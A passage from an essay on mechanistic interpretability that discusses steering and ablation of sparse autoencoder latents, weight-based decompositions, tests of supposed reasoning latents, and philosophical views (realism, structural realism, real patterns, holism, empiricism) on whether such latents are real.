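Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and an average token required 205 of them. When they varied the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count). In transcoders trained on the same model, by contrast, the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. This suggests that many of the extra transcoder latents were splits rather than new features.

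The decomposition is not yet accurate enough to be a final answer. With only the needed pieces on, the prediction loss was at least 2.94, compared with 2.71 for the original model. The original model had reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training. A long enough search also found combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces that ruined the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that their method makes fewer assumptions than dictionary learning because every combination of pieces is a set of weights that the original architecture could have. A transcoder, by contrast, can compute things that the MLP it replaces couldn't. But the two approaches aren't fully independent. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) shows that a transcoder can be rewritten as a decomposition of weights that reads along its encoder patterns and writes along its output directions. Both approaches also favour explanations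 with few active parts, so both could give wrong results for a network that spreads a computation over many parts. Nobody seems to have checked a large sample of individual SAE latents against pieces of the weights, though that would be the most useful comparison for judging a single latent.

### What manipulation adds

All these methods look for a feature but don't necessarily show what it does. In *Representing and Intervening*, Hacking makes a separate argument for believing in things nobody can see. Physicists searching for free quarks told him they changed the charge on a tiny niobium ball by spraying it with electrons or positrons. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real", because physicists understood the effects of electrons well enough to use them to investigate something else.

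Researchers manipulate latents in two main ways. In ablation, they remove a latent's contribution from an activation x:

x′ = x − zd

Here z is the latent's strength on that input and d is its direction. In steering, they add the direction, often scaled to the latent's maximum strength on some set of texts:

x′ = x + γ z_max d

The number γ sets how hard they push. In either case, the rest of the network then runs on x′ as usual.

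Steering differs from spraying electrons because a physicist can spray electrons only if they exist, whereas a researcher can add any vector to an activation, including a random one. If the output changes, the later layers respond to that direction, but this doesn't show that the network ever uses it without intervention. Ablation comes closer to testing this because it removes something that the SAE has attributed to the network's own activation, although the removed part may also contain bits of other features.

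Hacking's argument applies better when researchers use a component to produce a new, predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues found a piece of the weights that was active at the start of emoticons and changed the direction it wrote to, so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. The edit worked, but they had chosen a favourable case, and conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects.

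### What ablation has found

Ablation is most convincing when its effect can be predicted from an independent method. Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder latents matching these neurons, and when they ablated the latents' contributions, the model's accuracy at addition fell from 94.3% to 30.6%. Other latents wrote to the same part of the activation space, but none had a comparable effect.

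When an intervention changes a model's behaviour, the kind of change matters as well as its size. Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance, meaning only that changing it changes the behaviour, from its causal role, meaning what it does. In one example from Bushnaq and colleagues, a model that had read an opening angle bracket followed by two letters separated by a comma gave a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Ablating two pieces of the weights lowered this to 0.046 and shifted the prediction towards other closing marks, such as a round bracket. The pieces therefore seem to help choose the type of bracket, not just signal that something should close.

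Minder and colleagues used a different intervention to check their chat-only latents. They added the latents' contributions to the base model's activations, ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's normal ones. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, they took the 3,176 latents that looked most chat-specific by length. The top half closed 50% of the gap early in the response, while the bottom half closed only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the most extreme lengths did no better than the rest, but ranking the latents by the ratio test picked out the effective ones.

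The test also showed that both dictionaries had missed a lot. Adding every latent closed 78% of the gap early in the response but only 59% over the whole response. Over whole responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it reconstructed.

A striking ablation result is also weaker evidence if researchers found it by searching through many latents. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that interventions don't solve the problem of testing thousands of latents at once.

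### Supposed reasoning features

Several research groups have reported latents for reasoning, usually by comparing how latents fire on worked solutions and on ordinary text. But worked solutions contain many characteristic words, such as "wait" and "therefore". Ma, Liang and colleagues tested whether such latents respond to reasoning or to these words (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, ICML 2026).

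They give a reason to expect the second. Suppose every worked solution shares one cue with strength 1, while the reasoning also has a total strength of about 1 but varies across 100 perpendicular directions, so its strength along any one of them is typically about 0.1. With λ = 0.4, the L1 penalty subtracts 0.2 from every strength and sets any strength below 0.2 to zero. The cue keeps a strength of 0.8, but only about 1% of the reasoning's squared strength remains, even if the dictionary contains exactly the right directions.

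For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from ordinary text, and inserted a few of the words or short phrases that most activated each one into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the latents fired more strongly. Those figures include small effects, and a latent that responds a little to "therefore" could still be responding mainly to something deeper than the word. In the 14 combinations that the paper reports in most detail, 23% to 66% of the latents showed a large effect.

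Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, was used to test 248 of the remaining latents. For each latent, it generated a hypothesis about what the latent detected, then wrote text that contained no reasoning but should make the latent fire, and paraphrases of real reasoning that should not. Text without reasoning counted as a false alarm if it activated the latent to at least half of its maximum on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted as a miss if activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The process ran for up to ten rounds. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to a formal academic style.

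This is good evidence that firing more on worked solutions isn't enough to justify labeling a latent "reasoning". The fact that no latent passed is harder to interpret, because a determined search for counterexamples might defeat almost any latent. It would mean more if a latent already known to track its concept, perhaps a planted one, had passed the same test. Ma and colleagues also say that reasoning could be spread over many latents, which they didn't test.

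Finally, they steered Gemma 3 12B with its three top-ranked latents at γ = 2 and gave it two difficult tests, a mathematics competition and a set of multiple-choice science questions. The resulting changes don't look minimal, although the abstract describes them that way.

| Steering | Mathematics score | Science score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| With latent 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| With latent 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
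| With latent 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The science questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A score of 13.6% suggests that the steered model often failed to give a usable answer. The drops therefore don't show that these latents are involved in reasoning. Steering along a random direction of the same length might have done similar damage, but the comparison is only with the unsteered model.

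### How steering behaves in practice

Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's published steering demonstrations using public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, and they easily reproduced the basic effect. One latent fired on mentions of coffee in English, German and Japanese. Given "My favorite drink is", the model normally continued with a margarita, but it wrote about coffee when they strengthened the latent.

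The results depended heavily on the layer and the steering strength. Steering worked best in the middle layers, tended to produce chaotic text in early layers and had little effect in late ones. Useful strengths also varied between latents, with coefficients from 2 to 15 in the successful examples. Ronge and colleagues show that steering can be fragile, but they worked from selected examples and didn't measure an overall success rate.

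One case from Ronge and colleagues shows how steering can correct a label. A latent in a late layer had the automatic label "references to coffee", but it also fired on "coffin", apparently because both words begin with the token "coff". When they suppressed the latent and asked the model to continue a sentence about lowering something at a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words like "casket". This effect matched what the latent fired on. Testing it only on sentences about drinks would have confirmed the wrong label.

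### Why steering can work without normal use

Adding a direction can change the output even if the network never relies on that direction. The simplest reason is that the added amount may be larger than anything the network produces. Suppose a neuron in a later layer fires only when the activation's component along some direction w exceeds 2. A latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with w, and the latent's maximum strength on ordinary text is 5. The latent then contributes at most 1.5, and if nothing else in the activation points along w, the neuron never fires. Steering with γ = 2 adds the latent's direction at twice its maximum strength, or 10, which contributes 3 along w, so the neuron fires and the output changes, even though ablating the latent on ordinary text would change nothing.

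The effect may also pass through the text the model writes. Ma and colleagues point out that strengthening a latent for "wait" could make the model write "wait" more often. The model may well then reconsider its answer, as people do after that word in its training text. The output would contain more reasoning even though the latent only tracks a word.

SAEs whose directions had to stay close to their random starting points scored as well as ordinary SAEs on causal editing, so successful steering does not show that a latent's direction is accurate.

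Conversely, ablation may make a latent that the network normally uses seem unimportant. Hu and colleagues describe how, when researchers remove an attention head from a language model, later parts of the model can partly compensate, by an amount that varies between inputs. Disabling a component can also exaggerate its importance. Suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupted their singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recovered. The sudden silencing had upset other circuits that depended on the region's activity.

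Several precautions help with these problems:

- Steer within the range of strengths that the latent reaches on ordinary text.
- Run the same intervention with random directions of equal length, and with other latents that fire about as often.
- Write down beforehand which outputs should change and which should not.
- Ablate the latent on inputs where it normally fires, and check whether later layers compensate.

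Increasing the "recipes" latent modestly should make "minutes" more likely after "simmer for ten", and ablating it should make "minutes" less likely. Neither should have much effect on the prediction after "take two tablets every four", which is also an instruction with a number in it. If that prediction changes just as much, the latent probably concerns instructions in general. If nothing changes until the latent is at five times its normal maximum, the experiment shows that the network is sensitive to this direction, but not that the network uses it.

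## What kind of reality a feature that passes has

If a latent reappears in training runs with new seeds, scores higher than latents from random networks and changes the output as its label predicts, many researchers would call the feature real. But they could mean quite different things by that. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that interpretability researchers use "feature" to mean a neuron, a direction, an element of an SAE's dictionary or a component of a circuit. It attributes the confusion to genuine disagreement about the right level at which to analyse a network.

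Two latents from the GPT-2 experiment of Gerasimov and colleagues help to compare the main positions. One, called the negation latent here, fires on "no longer" and similar negations, and at least 91 of 95 retrained SAEs had a match for it. The other, the fragment latent, fires on words starting with "wa", "por" or "po", and at most four of the SAEs had a match for it. Unstable latents as a group span a subspace that recurs across SAEs, and the comparison below assumes that the fragment latent lies in it.

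### Realism about single directions

The strong feature hypothesis, the boldest realist position, holds that directions account for everything a network computes and that each direction has a meaning people can understand on its own. If so, a large enough dictionary would describe the network completely. Paulo and Belrose explain that this mattered to researchers because a complete list of features might let them check that a model will never lie.

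The best argument for realism is that the theory came before the findings. Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022 that networks store features as overlapping directions, and SAEs built on that idea then found thousands of readable latents. It would be a strange coincidence if the negation latent appeared from so many random starts without corresponding to anything in GPT-2. This supports the claim that *many* of a network's variables are directions, but it is little evidence that all of them are.

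One critic, who was working on SAEs at the time, raised several objections to the stronger claim. A network might have a variable that works like a loop counter in a program. Its direction could be valid and still mean nothing to someone who looked only at the text that activates it. Knowledge can also be tacit. The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because a long search gave it better results on average, without necessarily storing a reason anywhere. The stronger claim also risks an infinite regress. If a network understands "dog" by activating a dog direction, something must still interpret that direction, and eventually some machinery has to use a representation without producing another one.

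These objections seem to rule out a complete catalogue, but they don't count against any particular latent. GPT-2 could represent negation explicitly and do much else tacitly.

A realist can also ask for more than a direction that keeps coming back. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for a pattern of activations to represent a property:

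- The pattern carries information about the property.
- The network uses that information in its task.
- The pattern can misrepresent, so that putting it in the wrong place makes the network treat an input as having a property it lacks.

To test the third condition, a researcher could add the negation latent's direction while the model processes "she lives there" and see whether the model continues the text as if she had moved out. Recurrence under new seeds doesn't establish any of the three conditions. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that recurrence alone doesn't validate what a latent means.

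### Dictionaries as useful decompositions

Paulo and Belrose draw a more modest conclusion from the disagreement between seeds. They think researchers should look for useful ways to divide activation space into categories, which they can then divide further. Similarly, a country can have both postal and electoral districts without either set being the true one. Leask and colleagues' failure to find a dictionary size that gives a final list of parts fits this view well, as does the tendency of larger dictionaries to agree less.

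The view is attractive mainly because it requires few assumptions. Someone can use the negation latent to find passages or steer a model without believing that GPT-2 has one correct list of features.

However, Paulo and Belrose's own explanation of the disagreement weakens their case. They attribute it to the many local minima in the SAE's loss, where training can get stuck. If that is the cause, different runs could disagree even if one dictionary is best.

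The agreement between seeds also counts against this view. About half the latents for GPT-2 reappeared with almost every seed, but hardly any did when the network had random weights. If a dictionary were only a convenience, it would be odd for the network's training to make so much difference. A defender could reasonably reply that training gives a network more regularities worth summarising, and that similar SAEs summarise them in similar ways. But the defender would then be conceding that the regularities exist, which is most of what a moderate realist claims.

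Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a reason to want more than usefulness. Two networks could produce the same sums, one by looking up stored answers and the other by carrying digits. Describing the second as a lookup table would be wrong even if the description predicted every answer. They argue that a network that generalises contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, and that researchers should try to extract it. They define an explanation as faithful to the extent that the activations it gives for each layer match the network's.

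This is a good defence of realism about a computation's steps, but it doesn't establish realism about any particular dictionary. Two SAEs that reconstruct the same activations equally well are equally faithful by this definition, even if one groups "wa" with "por" and the other groups it with "wi". Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves point out that anyone who uses an SAE has already assumed that features are sparse and linear.

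### Subspaces as the real structure

A third position is that the subspace, or more generally the geometry, is real, and single latents are only coordinates. This resembles structural realism in the philosophy of science. In the 1820s Augustin Fresnel derived equations for how much light a surface reflects, thinking of light as vibrations in an elastic ether. Physicists later gave up the ether but kept the equations. Structural realists conclude that we should believe in the structure a successful theory describes, and be much more cautious about the objects that supposedly have it.

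On a flat map, one person can measure positions north and east, and another north-east and north-west. They will give every town different coordinates but agree on the distance between any two towns. A structural realist about networks counts as real whatever stays the same under such changes of axes. On this view, the fragment latent would be one arbitrary axis in a real subspace.

Besides the overlap between subspaces, Gerasimov and colleagues have some evidence that unstable latents tend to lie in the same region across seeds, even though their individual directions change. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a latent's direction alone whether it was unstable, then applied it to an SAE trained with another seed. Its F1 score was roughly 0.7 on both SAEs, compared with about 0.2 for calling every latent unstable.

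But any collection of latents spans some subspace, so the claim means little unless the subspace is small. In GPT-2, the subspace that unstable latents span is so large that a random direction would, on average, have 59% of its squared length inside it. For the plane in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment with planted features, the figure would be only 6%. Knowing that a latent lies in the shared subspace is therefore much more informative in the planted data than in GPT-2.

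The planted experiment is also a problem for the view that *only* the subspace is real, because the plane did contain 20 particular directions, which the SAEs failed to find reliably. A cautious structural realist can accept this and say only that the subspace is all we currently know about. A more radical one, who denies that any directions are privileged, would have been wrong here.

Later layers could also single out directions when the activations don't, for instance by using only one direction in a plane that the data fill evenly. The choice of axes would then matter for explaining the computation, so a structural realist needs to look for what stays the same in the weights as well as in the activations.

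### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a position between realism and mere usefulness. He was mainly interested in beliefs, which help us predict what people do although nobody has found them as separate objects in the brain. As *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* explains, Dennett's criterion is compression, so a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data shorter than a list of every detail, whether or not anyone has noticed it.

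Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, apply this to grammar in language models. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese even if they have never thought about it, so there is probably nothing in the head that consistently corresponds to a belief. Concepts from linguistics could similarly be real in a language model without matching any single mechanism. The philosophers Nefdt and Ladyman objected that complex patterns arise from simple rules in the Game of Life, a standard example of real patterns, whereas Futrell and Mahowald describe tidy grammar arising from a messy network. Futrell and Mahowald answer that beliefs are the better comparison, since the brain is messy too.

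Compression is easier to measure for an SAE than for a belief. Suppose a researcher wants to send GPT-2's activations to a colleague who already has the dictionary. Naming one of 16,384 latents takes 14 bits, and encoding its strength might take another six. Each latent used then adds 20 bits to the message but leaves less error to describe. If the error is like random noise spread evenly over 768 dimensions, using a latent shortens the whole message when it removes at least 3.5% of the remaining squared error.

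An average latent easily does this. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, 64 active latents explained about 89% of the variance, or about 1.4% each. Dropping one average latent would raise the unexplained variance from about 11% to 12.2%, so including it removes about 11% of the error. A latent that contributed a quarter as much would remove only about 3% and would not be worth its 20 bits. Unstable latents contributed much less than stable ones on average, so the fragment latent might well fail, though nobody has reported its individual contribution.

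Dennett's criterion doesn't depend on how many SAEs find a latent. If the fragment latent did save bits, it would be a real pattern that the other SAEs had missed or replaced with another. Dennett also allowed that two people can see different patterns in the same data, accept different amounts of error and both predict well, and that there may be no further fact about which of them is right. So two SAEs that divide word fragments differently could both have found real patterns.

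This tolerance is also the main weakness of the position. The philosopher McAllister notes that data contain many patterns, while the world, on one influential view, contains relatively few phenomena, and asks how we could tell which patterns are evidence of a phenomenon. Absorption illustrates the difficulty. In the earlier example of a parent feature and its child, the merged dictionary needed fewer active latents than the true one. If each active latent takes the same number of bits, the merged dictionary gives the shorter description. A code that recorded that the child never occurs without the parent would remove this advantage. So a distorted latent can allow better compression than the true one, depending on the code.

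Prediction is a better guide here than compression. The "starts with S" latent was part of an economical description, but it didn't fire on "short", so it would have led to a wrong prediction about what the network would do with that word. Anyone who applies Dennett's criterion to latents should therefore require them to predict the results of interventions as well as compress activations. Futrell and Mahowald also warn that an interpretability method with too much freedom can find structure that isn't there.

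### Holism

Holism about meaning is the view that what a word means depends on its relations to many or all other words. Language models seem to fit this view, because they place words with similar meanings close together. SAEs appear to offer a rival view, in which a word's meaning is made up of components. Perhaps a model represents "king" by combining *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*, and its distance from "queen" is only a result of that combination.

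Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, argues that adding up to an activation doesn't make SAE latents parts of its meaning. By analogy, if someone printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten strips, many strips would be identical, and a person could rebuild many words from a shared stock of them. But nobody could learn from the strips what the words mean.

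The labels of actual latents support Grindrod's view. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, four latents fire noticeably on "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. One tracks forms of "grow" and fires at 45% of its maximum strength. The other three fire at 8% to 15% of theirs, and track words ending in "-ing", words that lead up to "me" or "myself", and verbs to do with the body. The first latent carries nearly all the meaning, and its label just repeats the word. A random sample from Gemma Scope includes latents for roofing materials, air conditioning and aviation regulations, which are not plausible building blocks of other meanings.

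Grindrod concludes that latents belong in the same web of similarities as words, not beneath it. The argument concerns meaning rather than whether latents are artifacts, but it has a consequence for recurrence. In earlier work, Grindrod and colleagues held that two models capture a word's meaning in the same way to the extent that the word has the same nearest neighbours in both. If that also applies to latents, researchers should look for a latent's counterpart by comparing neighbours as well as directions. For the fragment latent, they would compare which fragments are close to which in each SAE.

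Grindrod admits that the argument has a weak point, because a web needs separate nodes but there is always a third direction between any two. Grindrod replies that we shouldn't expect a meaningful latent halfway between *salt* and *air conditioning*. That is plausible for salt, but less so for the curves that Bhalla and colleagues studied, such as days and calendar years, where intermediate positions seem meaningful. Grindrod allows that some meanings are continuous, and the geometry seems to describe those better than a web of separate latents does.

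### Believing only what the data show

Van Fraassen, who doubted that we see through microscopes, developed a general position called constructive empiricism. It holds that science aims at empirically adequate theories, meaning theories whose claims about observable things are true. On this view, scientists can accept a theory and work with it without believing in the unobservable things it describes.

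An empiricist can believe a great deal about a neural network because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, researchers can read every activation exactly and repeat any experiment perfectly. Van Fraassen's test was whether people can observe something unaided. Applied strictly, it would exclude numbers inside a computer, but an empiricist could relax it and count them as data. The empiricist then believes that the negation latent fires on certain text and that removing it has certain effects. The empiricist can treat the further claim, that negation is one of GPT-2's own variables, as a useful way of talking without believing it.

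*Experimental Artifacts and Scientific Realism*, the abstract of a philosophy talk at Washington University in St. Louis, objects that experimenters' aim of avoiding artifacts cannot be restated as the aim of fitting the data, because it is the aim of making contact with reality instead of our own handiwork. An artifact is usually in the data too. Researchers who fixed bacteria with osmium tetroxide, for example, did get pictures with mesosomes in them.

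An empiricist can reply that "artifact" means a result that fits the output of one procedure and fails elsewhere. If bacteria contained mesosomes, for example, they should have appeared in frozen cells too, and they didn't. This definition covers most of the checks on a latent. A gap that closes when L0 rises is an artifact in this sense, and so is a label that fails on new text.

The translation fails when two dictionaries fit every possible observation equally well. A realist can still suspect that one of them is an artifact, but an empiricist cannot express that suspicion. This problem is probably less serious for neural networks than for bacteria, because researchers can run almost any input or intervention. If two dictionaries made the same predictions about all of them, it would be hard to say what the suspicion was about. The objection is stronger as a description of motives, because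 researchers who look for artifacts usually want to know what the network is doing, and would not be satisfied to learn only that their dictionary had passed every test so far.

### Where the verdicts differ

| Position | Negation latent | Fragment latent |
|---|---|---|
| Realism about directions | Probably a variable of the network, if the network also uses it | An artifact, or a variable that most SAEs missed |
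| Useful decomposition | A handy category that most SAEs happen to share | A handy category for anyone with a use for it |
| Structural realism | Real, as a structure with one dimension | An arbitrary axis in a real subspace |
| Real patterns | Real if it compresses and predicts | Real on the same condition, however few SAEs find it |
| Holism | A unit whose meaning depends on its neighbours | One way of grouping fragments, whose similarities matter more |
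| Constructive empiricism | Worth accepting for its predictions, with no belief in a hidden variable | The same, as far as its predictions hold |

In practice, all six would let a researcher use the negation latent in an explanation once it had passed tests of its effects. They disagree more about the fragment latent, and one of those disagreements can be tested experimentally. If the realist is right that most SAEs missed a variable, a better method should keep finding the same directions inside the shared subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest looking for such a method. If the more radical structural realist is right, different methods will keep finding the same subspace with different axes, and no axis will have a special role in later layers. Neither result would change the views of the pragmatist and the empiricist, who make no claim about whether there are true directions to find.

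### Degrees of belief, latent by latent

In *Robustness and Reality*, the philosopher Markus Eronen suggests that we can make progress without first settling what it is to be real. On his account, we are justified in believing in something to the extent that scientists can detect, measure, produce or derive it, or use it to explain other things, in independent ways. Only the justification comes in degrees, so a latent's reappearance rate of 0.75 bears on how justified we are in believing in it, not on how real it is.

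In Eronen's main example, Horace Barlow and William Levick recorded from hundreds of cells in cats' retinas in the late 1960s and found three that responded slowly and steadily to the overall level of light. They called these cells luminance units and warned that treating them as a separate type was risky. No other experiment had found them and no theory predicted them. Decades later, other researchers discovered rare retinal cells that contain their own light-sensitive pigment and are very probably the same type. Scientists can now study these cells with several unrelated techniques, and the cells help explain how the body clock follows daylight.

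The cells were just as real in 1969, but nobody yet had good reason to believe in them. Eronen therefore holds that robust evidence is enough to justify belief in a thing, but that a thing can exist without it. The fragment latent could be in the same position as the luminance units. Because it is absent from 91 or more SAEs, we have little reason to believe in it, but this does not show that it is an artifact.

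For the negation latent, 95 retrainings add less support than 95 independent tests would, because they all share the same text and objective. Eronen thinks a new type of access usually adds more than another instance of the same type, so one well-designed ablation could add more than dozens of further seeds. A match in the next layer would help somewhat, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents with such matches were mostly stable. But neighbouring layers have similar activations, so this evidence isn't very independent.

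Eronen also argues that we can have better grounds for believing in a large thing than in its smallest parts. When the paper appeared, scientists had many ways to study neurons but few to detect the Higgs boson. The same can hold for a subspace and the latents in it. For the fragment latent, the evidence favours the subspace over the direction, but for the negation latent it favours the direction itself. A researcher can therefore consistently be a realist about one and agnostic about the other.

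This seems the right way to decide what to believe about particular latents, but it doesn't make the general positions redundant, because someone first has to say which claim the evidence supports. Repeated matches are evidence that a direction exists, but not that the label "negation" is correct or that the direction plays a role in GPT-2's computation, so each claim needs its own grade. Some assumptions also affect every latent at once. If GPT-2 represents most things as curves, thousands of latents could each look well supported and still be pieces of something that no single direction captures. Eronen adds that an antirealist could probably keep the whole scheme by grading how far to accept a theory as fitting the data, instead of how far to believe that a thing is real. The empiricist and the realist could then rank the latents in the same order and still disagree about what the ranking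 measures.
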